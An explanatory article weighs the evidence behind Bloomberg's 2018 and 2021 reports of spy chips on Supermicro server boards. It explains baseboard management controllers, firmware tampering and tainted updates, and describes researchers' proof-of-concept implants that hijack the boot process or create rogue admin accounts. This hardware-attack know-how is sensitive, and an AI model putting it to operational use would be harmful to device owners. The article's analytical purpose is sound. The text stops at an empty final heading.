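# What would count as proof in disputed hardware implant allegations

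## What is a hardware implant, and has one been shown to work?

A hardware implant is a component that someone secretly adds to a device, or alters inside it, to gain unauthorised access or control. The best-known allegation dates from October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had put tiny chips on server boards from Supermicro, a manufacturer in San Jose, California, and that some of those boards had reached Amazon and Apple. Bloomberg published a second report in 2021. The companies denied the story, US and UK agencies disputed it or said they knew nothing of it, and nobody has shown an altered board in public. Whether such an implant could work is the easiest part of the dispute to settle, but settling it requires some knowledge of the components on a server board.

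### The computer inside the server

A server's motherboard is its main circuit board. It holds the processors, the memory, the connections to disks and network, and many smaller parts that regulate power or steady electrical signals. Copper tracks running through several layers of the board link these parts. Some of the chips store firmware, which is software that runs before or beneath the operating system. The BIOS is the firmware that starts the server. It gets the processor and memory running, then hands control to the operating system, such as Linux or Windows. Reinstalling the operating system rewrites the disks but does not change the firmware.

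Server boards usually carry a second, much smaller computer called the baseboard management controller, or BMC. It lets administrators restart a crashed server or install a new operating system remotely, which is useful in a data centre that may hold thousands of servers with no staff nearby. HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, describes the BMC in *Lights Out* (2026) as a separate machine with its own processor, memory, operating system and user accounts. It runs as long as the power cord is live, even when the server itself is off.

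Whoever controls the BMC controls the server, because the BMC's remote administration functions are also useful to an intruder. Weaver (2018), in *The China SuperMicro Hack*, called the BMC effectively "god" on its machine. It can turn the power off and on, stand in for the keyboard and screen, and offer the server a virtual disk, so that the machine boots software of the intruder's choosing. Many BMCs can also potentially read and write the server's memory while the operating system is running. Theo Markettos, a hardware security researcher at the University of Cambridge, explained in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, posted the day after the 2018 article, that this is possible because the BMC doubles as a basic graphics card and so shares a fast internal connection with the server's other main components. According to Moore, researchers used this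 kind of access in 2019 to read the keys of the NotPetya malware out of a locked HPE server. Some boards and processor settings restrict access to memory, but an intruder can still control the server through the power switch, console and boot disk.

### Added chips, altered firmware and tainted updates

An intruder can get control of a BMC in several ways, which leave very different traces. Accounts of the Supermicro affair have tended not to distinguish between them.

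An added chip is an extra component on or inside the circuit board, and it was the central claim of the 2018 report. Hackaday's *Malicious component found on server motherboards supplied to numerous companies* (2018) pointed out that adding hardware, unlike hacking software, leaves physical evidence, although the part may be hard to find, and finding one buried between the layers of the board would take an X-ray. Someone who adds a chip to a finished board will generally need conspicuous wiring to connect it. Changing the board's layout before manufacture avoids that wiring, but the tracks then differ from the maker's design files. A board with an added chip can still have clean firmware.

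Altered firmware, by contrast, sits in a chip that belongs on the board, so the board still matches its design exactly. An investigator can detect the change by comparing the chip's contents with the firmware the manufacturer published, and can share a copy for others to check. But an owner may unknowingly erase the evidence with a routine update, or wrongly believe that an update has removed the malicious code. Moore recounts that iLOBleed, malicious code that the security firm Amnpardaz found in the BMCs of HPE servers in 2021, faked a firmware upgrade and stayed in place. An investigator therefore has to read the chip directly, because the version number that the BMC reports proves little.

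A tainted update is malicious code that arrives through the supplier's own update service. Once installed, it may be indistinguishable from any other altered firmware, but it leaves evidence outside the server in the file on the supplier's site, the download records, and identical code at other customers who took the same update. It also points to a different culprit or victim, because the intruder had to get into the supplier's systems and never had to touch a board. According to NCC Group's *Much ado about hardware implants*, the 2018 article that alleged implanted chips also claimed that someone had put a backdoor into network-card firmware updates in 2015.

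A report of one kind of tampering could become a report of another as people retell it. A commenter on the security writer Bruce Schneier's 2021 post *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* sketched a possible sequence: Supermicro ships some systems with malicious code in the BIOS, somebody describes the chip that holds the BIOS as a malicious chip, and the next person says that a malicious chip was added. This is conjecture, but a witness who heard about "a bad chip" secondhand may be describing any of the three, and only an added chip would leave an extra part on the board.

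### In the factory or in transit

Tampering with a device during design or manufacture is called seeding, and tampering with it on its way from the maker to the customer is called interdiction.

Interdiction is well documented. Papers leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, describe a unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepting shipments of network equipment, opening the boxes, fitting implants and resealing the packages for delivery. The security researcher Trammell Hudson reviewed this record in a December 2018 talk, *Modchips of the State*. Products in an NSA catalogue included GODSURGE, a hardware implant for Dell servers, FIREWALK, a processor inside a network socket, and some implants that were purely firmware. Hardware implants therefore do exist, and a state agency had a range of them.

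Bloomberg alleged seeding, which is harder than interdiction. Hudson had visited a circuit-board factory in Guangzhou to see what it would involve. Adding tracks means altering the production files, and an automated optical inspection compares each bare layer with the file it should match. A part hidden between the layers has to go in when the factory presses them together, a stage that normally involves no soldering, so there is no reason for the tools to be in the room. The part must then get past an electrical test of the finished board. Even if this succeeds, the factory makes enormous numbers of boards and usually doesn't know where each will end up, so the implants may reach customers who find them, and a chip inside a circuit board has no innocent explanation. Interdiction, by contrast, reaches one target and leaves plenty of doubt about who did it.

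Clive Robinson disputed the point about targeting in a comment under Schneier's earlier post, *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018). He argued that a bulk or custom order tells the factory who the buyer is, and that a handful of altered boards might be enough because servers in a data centre connect to one another over trusted links. Weaver noted that customising servers for mass installations was one of Supermicro's selling points. The objection that a factory cannot target particular buyers is therefore much weaker for a very large customer, though an attacker would still have to deal with the production files, the inspections and the people on the factory floor.

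### What the demonstrations showed

Markettos worked from the pictures in the Bloomberg article, a Supermicro manual and a copy of the BMC firmware from Supermicro's website, without building anything. The article's animation placed the alleged chip on a spare mounting position between the BMC and the flash chip that probably held its firmware, which he judged to be just the right place to attack. The BMC on that board model was about as powerful as a mobile phone of the mid-2000s, ran Linux, and seemed to accept firmware without checking any signature. A small chip there might only need to change the start-up process so that the BMC fetched its software from somewhere else on the network, so it would not have to contain a whole spying program.

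Markettos said his analysis assumed that someone had changed both the board design and the robotic assembly, that the BMC's start-up program had the network option switched on ("a substantial if"), and that the BMC could reach an outside machine. He also took the pictures largely at face value. One reader replied that the supposed silicon chip in the photograph looked like the orientation mark on an ordinary radio component. Working from few facts and a lot of supposition, Markettos concluded that the story seemed to "pass the sniff test".

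Hudson then built an implant that replaced a tiny resistor on the line between the flash chip and the BMC. It changed a small part of the data passing through, so that the BMC ran his command while starting up. The command only printed a message to prove that it had run. Hudson was responding to Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, who had written that an outsider could hardly make a device communicate with the BMC without complete knowledge of a secret design. Hudson didn't need that knowledge, because the flash chip was a standard part with a public data sheet. He also found that reading out the flash chip would not have exposed the device, because it altered the data only in transit.

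Hudson acknowledged that his implant was rough. The recorded demonstration ran on a simulated server, where the attack succeeded about half the time. He told his audience that it worked "maybe 1 in 8" times on real hardware, and later corrected the figure to about 1 in 80. The part was larger than the resistor it was meant to replace, and TechSpot's *Hobbyists can plant hidden spy chips on motherboards for $200* reports that he attached it with external wires. Hudson regarded reliability and size as engineering problems that a well-funded adversary could solve. That is a reasonable judgment, since a capable processor fits easily into the space, but he did not build a device that solved them.

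Monta Elkins, a researcher at the security firm Foxguard, made the cheapest version in 2019, and it worked on a real product. He took a chip five millimetres square from a two-dollar hobby board and soldered it inside a Cisco firewall, a device that filters traffic between a network and the outside world, using a $150 hot-air soldering station and a $40 microscope. Naked Security's *Soldering spy chips inside firewalls is now a cheap hack, shows researcher* reports that as the firewall started, the chip imitated an administrator plugged into the maintenance port and used the password-recovery feature to create a new account. In a later demonstration, *Demo of a Nation-State-Style Chipping Attack on Cisco Firewalls*, Elkins stressed that the attack comes back after the owner patches the firewall or reinstalls its software.

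Elkins assumed physical access to each device, so the method scales badly and resembles interdiction far more than seeding. This group of demonstrations left out the parts of the Bloomberg account that would have been difficult: putting a part between the layers of a board, getting an altered design through a factory's inspections, and running an implant for months in a large company's data centre without anyone noticing the traffic.

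### Easier routes

Schneier at first found the 2018 story plausible but did not believe it, partly because, he said, there are "easier, more effective, and less obvious ways" of putting backdoors into networking equipment. An attacker who can take control of a BMC through a flaw in its firmware does not need access to a factory.

BMC firmware has many such flaws. In August 2026 Moore presented the results of a long examination of it, which TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* summarised as more than a dozen new vulnerabilities in products from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. Moore's slides give a fuller count of 123 confirmed findings, 23 of them rated critical or high, with 35 draft advisories to eight vendors. Most of the flaws require a valid login, but some do not. Once Moore included the new findings, the share of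 management devices on the public internet, mostly BMCs, that an attacker could take over without credentials rose from 2 to 23 percent. On the company networks he sampled, it rose from 8 to 29 percent. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, reports that some of the exposed controllers manage machines with a million dollars' worth of GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models, behind a web login with no password. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* advises owners to isolate BMCs from the internet and patch as fixes appear. In September the company also disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware that several large makers build on.

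The flaws found in 2026 are only indirect evidence of what a spy would have done in 2015, the year in which Bloomberg placed the discovery of the chips. But BMC security was hardly better then, and anyone who wanted to get into a Supermicro server had public research to start from. In 2013, Dan Farmer published basic defects in the BMC login protocol, and a survey counted about 100,000 controllers exposed to the internet, roughly 40 percent of them vulnerable. In 2014, researchers disclosed a way to obtain passwords from Supermicro's BMCs in particular.

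Easier routes make an added chip a less likely choice, especially for bulk use, but not an irrational one. Well-run operators keep their BMCs on a closed management network, as a cluster administrator pointed out in the discussion under Markettos's post, so the number of exposed BMCs is a poor guide to how easily anyone could have reached Amazon's. (The same isolation would hinder an added chip that needed to contact its owner, unless it used the server's main network connection.) A chip also survives the firmware update that customers often install before using a server, although iLOBleed suggests that good malicious firmware can too. The NSA had firmware implants in its catalogue but still made hardware ones. Schneier himself wrote in 2021 that he seemed to have been wrong about the story, because of the testimony in Bloomberg's second report.

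### Possible and actual

In October 2018, NCC Group distinguished "is it possible" from "did it actually happen", and the demonstrations address the first question. They refute the claim that an outsider could not make an added part work with a BMC, but not Liang's other claim, that his company's checks would have caught one. Hudson agreed with him that the manufacturing process is very difficult to attack. The demonstrations provide almost no evidence that Chinese operatives altered Supermicro boards, because Hudson and Elkins could have built the same devices whether or not anyone had done so before them.

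The Bloomberg account's technical plausibility does not show that it is true, because a description that matches what experts would do may come from the experts rather than from people who saw the attack. Hudson noticed that the illustration put the chip exactly where he would have put it, and inferred that the article had had competent technical review. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security specialist and one of the article's only two named sources, had reason to interpret the resemblance differently. Securing Hardware's *Hardware implants* (2018) reproduces his account of how one might attack a server board, which he wrote from a photograph in September 2017, thirteen months before the Bloomberg article was published. FitzPatrick later expressed doubts about the article and felt that it had taken his quotes out of context, according to River Loop Security (2018).

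## What did the 2018 and 2021 reports allege, and on whose word?

Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley wrote both Bloomberg Businessweek reports. *The Big Hack*, published on 4 October 2018, was about added chips. *The Long Hack*, published on 12 February 2021, placed those chips in a longer history that also included altered firmware and a tainted update. Together the reports contain about nine separate claims, each with its own witnesses, and a reader can doubt some of them without doubting the rest, although most arguments treat the reports as one story to accept or reject.

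### Chips at Amazon and Apple

The 2018 report begins with Elemental Technologies, a video-processing company that Amazon was considering buying in 2015 and whose servers used Supermicro boards. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, hired an outside firm to check Elemental's security, and Elemental's staff sent several servers to the firm in Ontario, Canada. Robertson and Riley wrote that testers there found a microchip, not much bigger than a grain of rice, that was not part of the boards' design.

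Joe FitzPatrick went through the report line by line that October to identify the source of each claim, and posted his notes a year later in Securing Hardware's *The Big Hack*. Robertson and Riley attributed the security review and the shipment to Ontario, neither of which is surprising, to one person familiar with the process. They gave no source for the next sentence, which says the testers found the chip.

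Robertson and Riley's best evidence for the chip comes much later in the article. One person had seen a detailed report that the outside firm prepared for Amazon. A second had seen digital photographs and X-ray images of the chips in a later report by Amazon's security team. Robertson and Riley did not claim that either source had handled a board. They also cited one US official who said Amazon had given government investigators access to sabotaged hardware. If that official was right, the government has had a specimen at some point.

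The Apple claim has more sources than the others but less detail. Three senior insiders said that Apple, too, found malicious chips on Supermicro boards in the summer of 2015. A fourth person put the discovery around May, after odd network activity and firmware problems. Robertson and Riley did not say what any of the four had seen. Two of the insiders said that Apple told the FBI, and one said that it began removing all its Supermicro servers within weeks. Four national security officials confirmed that Apple was a victim. But a US official cited in the same article said that Apple never let investigators see its facilities or the hardware, so the four officials must have learned about Apple indirectly, perhaps all from the same source.

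The article stated that in one case at Amazon's data centre in Beijing, the chips were thin enough to sit between the fibreglass layers of the board, a claim based on one person who saw pictures. Someone familiar with Amazon's investigation said the company's security team could not see how to remove the equipment without alerting the attackers, and described Amazon's later sale of the data centre's assets to its Chinese partner as a way to "hack off the diseased limb". FitzPatrick wondered why the Chinese military would put its most elaborate implants in a building it probably had the legal power to enter. He guessed that the pictures came from a research report about possible techniques.

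### Thirty companies, four factories and 17 sources

Robertson and Riley attributed the figure of almost 30 affected companies to one official, and later in the article to "a person familiar with the U.S. probe". These may be the same person, or two people who read the same document. The reporters did not publish a list. FitzPatrick pointed out that nearly any list of 30 technology companies would include Apple, so Apple's presence on one would mean little without knowing what the companies on it had in common.

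The account of how the chips got onto the boards is an intelligence finding that nobody could have reached by examining a board. Two officials said operatives from a unit of the People's Liberation Army had inserted the chips during manufacture. One person briefed on the evidence said US agencies had traced the chips to four subcontracting factories by intercepting communications, using informants in Taiwan and China, and tracking people's phones. According to the article, middlemen asked those factories to change the board designs and offered bribes. FitzPatrick thought this passage read like an explanation of how it might be done rather than an account of what happened.

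Bloomberg has relied most on its statement that 17 people "confirmed the manipulation of Supermicro's hardware and other elements of the attacks". This number doesn't show how many people confirmed the hardware manipulation, because a person who confirmed only that Amazon had hired a security firm, or that the FBI was investigating something, would have confirmed an element of the attacks. The article describes eleven of the 17 as six current and former national security officials, three Apple insiders and two people inside AWS. It does not say who the other six were or which parts they confirmed.

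Two outside attempts to count the sources reached different results. ServeTheHome's *Bloomberg Sources Raise Questions* got to sixteen by including six former Supermicro employees, and wrongly stated that Bloomberg had cited nobody from Amazon. It was right about the six employees. Robertson and Riley quoted them on the use of Mandarin in Supermicro's offices, and never wrote that they had seen tampering. FitzPatrick numbered each apparent source, assuming that an "official", an "insider" and a "person" were always different people, which he admitted was guesswork. On his reading, everything of substance about the Amazon chips came from one or two people who had read one or two reports.

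### The telecom company

Five days after the first report, Robertson and Riley published another, this time with a named witness, Yossi Appleboum. He was co-chief executive of Sepio Systems, a company that sells protection against rogue hardware. Dark Reading's *Bloomberg* (2018) reports that his firm had surveyed the data centre of an unnamed major US telecommunications company. According to Fox Business' *Hacked Supermicro system at US telecom firm*, experts noticed unusual communications from a Supermicro server, inspected it, and found an implant on its Ethernet connector, the socket for the network cable. Appleboum gave Bloomberg evidence of this, but Bloomberg did not publish it.

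Appleboum is the only named witness in any of the reports who claimed direct knowledge of an altered machine, but he described a different device in a different part of the server, found three years later. Robertson and Riley reported his conclusion that someone had modified the server at the factory, but he told ServeTheHome that the tampering had probably happened in transit to the data centre. He also said that many vendors were affected, a view Bloomberg's article did mention, and that he was angry at how Bloomberg had used his work against Supermicro. If the version he gave ServeTheHome is right, the telecom case is an example of interdiction and does little to support the claim that Chinese factories were planting devices on Supermicro's boards.

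### What the 2021 report added

For *The Long Hack*, Robertson and Riley drew on interviews with more than 50 people from law enforcement, the military, Congress, intelligence agencies and private companies, according to Wccftech. In the passage Schneier reproduced, 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials said the government had been looking into China's use of Supermicro products for much of the past decade. Five of them said the FBI had begun monitoring a small group of Supermicro workers around 2012, under warrants from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. These accounts are good evidence of an investigation but weaker evidence of tampering, because investigators seek such warrants to find out what people are doing. Robertson and Riley acknowledged that they did not know whether or how the investigation had ended.

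They made three main claims about tampering, and only one of them concerned added chips.

The earliest allegation concerned altered firmware. In 2010, the reporters wrote, the Pentagon found thousands of Supermicro servers sending information about its networks to China. Six former senior officials described an internal investigation of this. PC Perspective's *Announcing The Supermicro Spy Chip Sequel* (2021) explains that the attackers had supposedly hidden extra code in spare space on the BIOS chip, and that this code loaded into the server's main memory and contacted a remote machine.

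The second was about a tainted update. According to Vumetric's summary (2021), Intel found in 2014 that a Chinese hacking group had got into its network through a server that fetched malicious code from a supplier's update site. The supplier was Supermicro, and Intel blamed a state-sponsored group known as APT 17, according to Prucková in *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*. Intel told Bloomberg that it had caught the problem early and lost no data. This is the only claim in the two main reports where the named victim agreed that something had happened.

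The third allegation was again about added chips. Robertson and Riley wrote that, starting in 2015, the FBI warned several companies that Chinese operatives had hidden an extra chip in Supermicro servers. They conceded in the same article that no customer had acknowledged finding malicious chips on Supermicro boards. Several of the executives who were warned said the FBI had given them too little detail to look for the chips.

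These distinctions began to disappear as soon as other people summarised the article. DCD, a data-centre trade publication, reported that the Pentagon's servers had been sending out data because of "secret chips on Supermicro motherboards", although the original claim was about code in a chip that belonged there. Prucková's entry in a reference work on cyber law says the whole series of incidents involved an extra chip the size of a grain of rice, and names APT 17 as the suspect in all of them, although Intel had been talking about its own network. Both writers were working from the published article. People who heard about these incidents in a briefing, years before they spoke to a reporter, had more opportunity to make the same mistake.

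For each claim, the closest contact with the evidence that Bloomberg described was as follows.

| Claim | Kind of tampering | Sources | Closest contact with the evidence | What Bloomberg published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elemental servers, 2015 | Added chip | Two people who had seen reports; two AWS insiders and an official on the wider story | One saw a written report, one saw photographs and X-rays; an official said that investigators had access to hardware | Illustrations, but no photograph of a specimen |
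| Apple, 2015 | Added chip | Three insiders, four officials, one other person | Not stated | No images or documents |
| Amazon's Beijing data centre | Added chip, in one case between the board's layers | One person on the chips; one, perhaps the same, on Amazon's response | Saw pictures | No images or documents |
| Almost 30 companies affected | Added chip | One official and one "person", perhaps the same | Not stated | No list |
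| Four subcontracting factories | Added chip, by seeding | One person; two officials on the military unit | Briefed | No factory names |
| US telecom company, 2018 | Implant on a network socket | Appleboum | His firm surveyed the data centre; experts inspected the server | No images, no company name |
| Pentagon servers, 2010 | Altered firmware | Six former officials | Knew of an internal investigation | No code |
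| Intel, 2014 | Tainted update | Accounts of Intel's findings; Intel confirmed an incident | The victim's own investigation | No malicious file |
| FBI warnings, from 2015 | Added chip | Several executives and former officials, some of them named | Briefed; one passed on other people's examination of boards | No images or briefing papers |

### What the named witnesses knew

In the 2021 report, unlike the 2018 one, several people put their names to the allegation. A commenter on Schneier's post about it complained that the report never made clear who had "actually laid eyes on compromised hardware". None of the six people below claimed to have seen any.

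Mike Janke, a former Navy SEAL who co-founded the venture capital firm DataTribe, said that in early 2018 the FBI briefed two security companies he advised. He said the companies then examined the tampered boards and confirmed that the chips were there. They could not discuss the work publicly but had shared details with him. Janke's statement is the most important in the article because it describes laboratory work on actual boards and roughly identifies who did it. However, it is secondhand, and nobody from either company has publicly confirmed it.

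In an unclassified briefing in 2015, FBI agents told Mukul Kumar, then chief security officer at the chip designer Altera, about a chip that was not supposed to be on the board and was "calling home" to China. They said it affected thousands of servers. Kumar heard the warning first-hand and had no obvious reason to invent the briefing, but he could not test the FBI's claim because Altera did not use Supermicro's products.

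Mike Quinn, who had held senior security roles at Cisco and Microsoft, said that US Air Force officials had briefed him about added chips while he worked for a company that might bid for Air Force contracts. The officials wanted to make sure the work would not involve Supermicro equipment. Bloomberg agreed not to reveal the company or the date. The officials presumably believed they had a reason to avoid Supermicro, so Quinn's account is evidence of what the Air Force thought. His technical description is less convincing. Quinn recalled hearing that the chip "was blended into the trace on a multilayered board". Clive Robinson replied on Schneier's blog that a trace is only a copper track, whose width and surroundings engineers control so that fast signals arrive intact. A chip would need power and more than one connection, and would disturb those signals. Robinson concluded that at least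 one of the three people in the chain (the Air Force official, Quinn and the reporter) had not understood what they were describing. He may be right, but the underlying event could still have happened, since people often repeat technical facts badly.

Darren Mott, who had run counterintelligence investigations from the FBI's office in Huntsville, Alabama, said a well-placed colleague had told him about "an additional little component" on Supermicro's boards. They spoke in October 2018, the month Bloomberg published its first report, when people in the field were discussing it. The colleague may have had independent knowledge, but the timing makes it hard to tell how much of the description came from the case and how much from the news.

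The other two added little about chips. Jay Tabb, a former senior FBI official, spoke in general terms about Chinese interference with Supermicro's products and declined to discuss the investigation. Adrian Gardner, a former chief information officer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, said he had learned of an attack involving Supermicro before he left the agency in 2013, but would not say what he had been told. He also said the government should keep the company's equipment out of sensitive networks. A date of 2013 or earlier fits the Pentagon's firmware incident better than the chips, which Bloomberg placed in 2015.

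Together these six make it likely that parts of the US government believed there was a problem with Supermicro hardware, and that the FBI told companies so. Only Janke's account, if accurate, shows that the belief was correct.

### FitzPatrick and the problem of prompting

FitzPatrick had spoken to Robertson in 2017 about how hardware implants work in theory. When the article came out, he told the security podcast *Risky Business* that he was uneasy. Gruber (2018) published part of the transcript on his technology blog, Daring Fireball. FitzPatrick said the technical details seemed to have come from his own conversations with Robertson, and he was surprised that "100 percent of what I described was confirmed by sources". The podcast's host, Patrick Gray, suggested that the sources might have agreed with him because he had described such attacks correctly. FitzPatrick replied that he either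 had excellent foresight "or something else is going on".

He had specific reasons to suspect the second, one of which concerned the pictures. In September 2018 Robertson asked him what a "signal amplifier or coupler" looked like, and FitzPatrick sent a link to a tiny coupler in an electronics catalogue. AppleInsider's *Security researcher cited in Bloomberg's China spy chip investigation casts doubt on* quotes him as saying that this was the exact part in all of Bloomberg's images. The pictures that readers took for the chip therefore show an ordinary catalogue component and are not evidence of what anyone found. But Robertson already had the word "coupler" when he asked, so someone else had given him that part of the description.

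FitzPatrick's other reason is more troubling. He had seen an early version of the paragraph explaining how the implants worked, and it quoted him and cited no one else. In the published version, Robertson and Riley attributed the explanation to "two people familiar with the chips' operation". FitzPatrick suspected that the reporters had shown these people the wording and that they had approved it. If so, a reader can learn very little from the paragraph about what the two people knew before they read it.

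Bloomberg replied to AppleInsider that FitzPatrick was not one of its 17 sources, that his quotation was plainly hypothetical, and that primary sources with "direct knowledge of the compromised Supermicro hardware" had "described, confirmed, and elaborated on" how the implant worked. This does not address FitzPatrick's complaint, because describing a detail is very different from confirming it, and Bloomberg did not say which details its sources had described and which they had confirmed.

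FitzPatrick had also raised his doubts with Robertson before publication, saying that altering BMC firmware remotely would be easier and that the extra parts might be counterfeits or have some legitimate purpose. Robertson agreed that the story "sounded crazy" but said that lots of sources had corroborated it. FitzPatrick's scepticism carries more weight because he makes his living from hardware security and said himself that fear of implants was good for his business. But a year later he was still sure that there was "some truth behind what happened". His best guess was that Amazon had found some odd parts, told officials, and later identified them as counterfeits or clumsy repairs.

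### Technical errors and secondhand sources

ServeTheHome, a site that reviews servers, attacked the 2018 article on technical grounds. Its writer knew the hardware well and disclosed that he dealt regularly with Supermicro's staff for his reviews. Some of his objections were weaker than they looked. Bloomberg's description implied that attackers could reach data on servers that were switched off. ServeTheHome objected that the disks in such a server have no power, but a reader pointed out that the BMC could switch the server on. ServeTheHome also presented Joe Grand, the other named expert in the article, as having called the attack implausible, but Grand had written that *finding* a well-made implant was difficult and unlikely, and that he had seen no proof of this one.

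ServeTheHome's *Investigating Implausible Bloomberg Supermicro Stories* made a stronger point about the absence of pictures. None of the 17 sources seemed to have produced a photograph of the chip, even though the servers had supposedly been examined outside the data centres where cameras are banned. Bloomberg reported that photographs and X-rays existed and that at least one source had seen them. A source who leaked such an image might well have been identified and prosecuted, so the absence is understandable, but it left readers with only a description.

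Bloomberg stood by the article and said its editors had vetted it thoroughly, but it did not answer these objections one by one. In the 2021 report, Robertson and Riley defended the first one more fully, writing that it had "only captured part of a larger chain of events". Hackett (2021) noted in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions* that they did not develop their claims about Apple and Amazon, and mentioned the two companies only to say that both had asked for a retraction. The new report thus gave more support to the claim that China had targeted Supermicro, but almost none to the claims about Apple and Amazon that had made the first report famous.

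Matt Tait, a security researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, made the most detailed criticism of Bloomberg's 2021 report. Hackett quotes him as saying that the story was too big, and the denials too blunt and numerous, to rest on "third- and fourth-hand sourcing". Tait wrote that Bloomberg should publish any documents it had. Gruber (2021) also quotes his suggestion that officials had given briefings about a bad Supermicro firmware update in 2016, and that repeated retelling had turned this into a story about tiny chips.

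Tait was right about most of the named witnesses, but not about Kumar, who heard the warning directly from FBI agents. Kumar was briefed in 2015, so the briefing cannot have been a garbled version of an episode that happened in 2016, as Tait suggested. But the episode may have started earlier. The Register's *Decoding the Chinese Super Micro super spy-chip super-scandal* (2018) gives 2015 as the year when hackers infected a network driver on Supermicro's customer site, which Apple then installed by accident, and Intel's tainted update came a year before that. A confusion that began with those incidents would fit the dates, but it would leave unexplained why FBI agents, who should have known the difference, spoke to Kumar about a chip. According to Hackett, Bloomberg had made no further statement about the sequel four days after it appeared.

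### Confirmation and retraction

*The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* had each put resources into confirming the 2018 report and "come up empty-handed", according to the *Post*'s media critic Erik Wemple, quoted in *Bloomberg needs to explain the reporting in its hacking story* (Roush, 2018). Wemple also heard that Bloomberg's own editorial staff were frustrated that no competitor had matched the story. The other papers' failure to confirm the story counts against it, but only moderately, since sources who risk prosecution may speak only to one reporter they trust. In 2021 Nicholas Weaver wrote in a comment on Schneier's post that he would believe nothing from the same reporters on security until other outlets confirmed it.

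Riley expected quick confirmation. The day after the first report, he wrote in a message that Gruber (2021) later quoted that "there is physical evidence out there in the world" and that it would be hard to keep more details from emerging. In May 2023, Daring Fireball (2023) noted that no such chip had turned up in nearly five years and Bloomberg had never retracted the report.

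## What did the companies and agencies deny, and what could they have known?

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all rejected Bloomberg's first report on the day it appeared, and several US and UK officials commented on it over the next two weeks. Supermicro (2021) listed many of the officials' remarks as rebuttals, but the officials had said quite different things. Some people said the events had not happened, some that they had found or seen nothing, and some that nobody had told them of a problem. Two agencies said they had no reason to doubt the companies, and in 2021 the NSA said it could not confirm an incident in Bloomberg's second report. Except for the statements that nothing had happened, all of these could be true even if somebody had tampered with Supermicro's boards. The value of each statement depends mainly on what the speaker could have known.

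### What Apple and Amazon said they had not found

Bloomberg reported that Apple and Amazon had themselves discovered the chips. To contradict the report, the two companies needed to know only what their own staff had found and done, not the condition of every server they owned.

Apple (2018) said it had "never found malicious chips, 'hardware manipulations' or vulnerabilities purposely planted in any server". It denied any contact with the FBI or another agency about such an incident, and said it was under no gag order or other confidentiality obligation. Bloomberg had reported that Apple replaced about 7,000 Supermicro servers. Apple replied that data from Topsy, a social-media search company it had bought, was on about 2,000 Supermicro servers, not 7,000, and that its voice assistant, Siri, had never run on Supermicro machines. Apple did not say how many Supermicro servers it had owned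 in all. An Apple security engineer told BuzzFeed News that the company had removed none of the servers, "not 7,000, not 2,000". The Daily Beast reported that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said there was "no truth to this".

Apple had had a year to investigate. Bloomberg's reporters first approached it in October 2017, and it replied in detail, on the record, that November. According to BuzzFeed News, Apple's staff investigated the claims and also searched for unrelated incidents that might have inspired them. They had little evidence to work from. "No hardware. No chips. No emails," said an engineer who took part. Without a specimen or a photograph, they mostly looked for signs that colleagues had once found something, such as reports or people who remembered an investigation.

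Apple also said it inspected servers for vulnerabilities and updated their firmware before using them. CRN's *Apple Sends Letter To Congress Denying China Hack* reproduces a letter to the House and Senate commerce committees in which George Stathakopoulos, Apple's vice president for information security, said its tools constantly scanned for the kind of outgoing traffic Bloomberg had described and had found none. These checks are good at catching malware but poorly suited to finding an added chip. A firmware update leaves such a chip in place, and monitoring traffic works only if the chip sends something the tools recognise. Apple did not mention X-raying boards or comparing them with design files. Its statements are therefore much stronger evidence that it never found a chip than that its servers never contained one.

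Bloomberg had partly anticipated the denial by reporting that Apple kept the details secret even from most of its staff. If only a handful of people knew, an internal search might have missed them. But Bloomberg also reported that Apple replaced thousands of servers within weeks. That would have been far harder to hide from Apple's executives than a laboratory report, because many people would have had to order the new machines, install them and dispose of the old ones, and the purchases would have left records.

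Steve Schmidt, chief information security officer of AWS, signed Amazon's public denial, *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek's Erroneous Article*. He wrote that Amazon had never found modified hardware or malicious chips in Supermicro motherboards in any Elemental or Amazon system, and had not taken part in any government investigation. He also wrote that Amazon had commissioned a single outside security report before buying Elemental, and that the report identified no problems with chips or hardware. Bloomberg had admitted that it had never seen this report. Schmidt said that Amazon's Chinese partner, Sinnet, had owned and run the Beijing data centre from the start, and that the later sale was a transfer of equipment required by new Chinese regulations.

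Rayne's *Rattled* reprints and annotates a fuller answer that Amazon gave Bloomberg. The outside auditors had reported four security problems with Elemental's Supermicro motherboards, all in a web application for managing the boards, and had rated two of them critical. Supermicro had disclosed the flaw behind those two in December 2013, and Elemental had told its customers how to fix it the following month. These were not the hardware problems Bloomberg described, but someone who heard about the report secondhand might later have thought it concerned hardware. The photographs and X-rays that another of Bloomberg's sources described seeing are harder to explain this way.

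Amazon denied only malicious chips and modified hardware, so Rayne asked several times in the notes about altered firmware. If Amazon's staff had found altered firmware and a source had misdescribed it as a chip, Schmidt's statement could be literally true. Apple's denial covers firmware too, since planted firmware would count as a vulnerability "purposely planted" in a server. Amazon summarised its audit report instead of publishing it, and did not name the firm that wrote it.

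### The infected driver of 2016

Apple guessed that the mistake had arisen from a 2016 incident, when it found an infected driver (software that lets an operating system use a particular device) on a single Supermicro server in one of its laboratories. It had concluded that the infection was accidental and not aimed at Apple. The driver apparently came from Supermicro's own customer site, which would make this a small example of a tainted update.

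One of BuzzFeed News's sources at Apple described the malware as common and blamed it on Supermicro's poor security practices. "We lost confidence in the vendor," the source said. Apple stopped buying from Supermicro that year, for reasons it described as unrelated to Bloomberg's story. A security problem may therefore well have contributed to that decision even if there was no chip.

The incident accounts for much of what Bloomberg's sources said about Apple, namely that it had a security problem with Supermicro equipment and that the business relationship then ended. It does not account for the 2015 date, the report to the FBI or the three insiders who spoke of chips, and it has no connection with Amazon. Apple offered this explanation only as its "best guess".

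### What nobody told Supermicro

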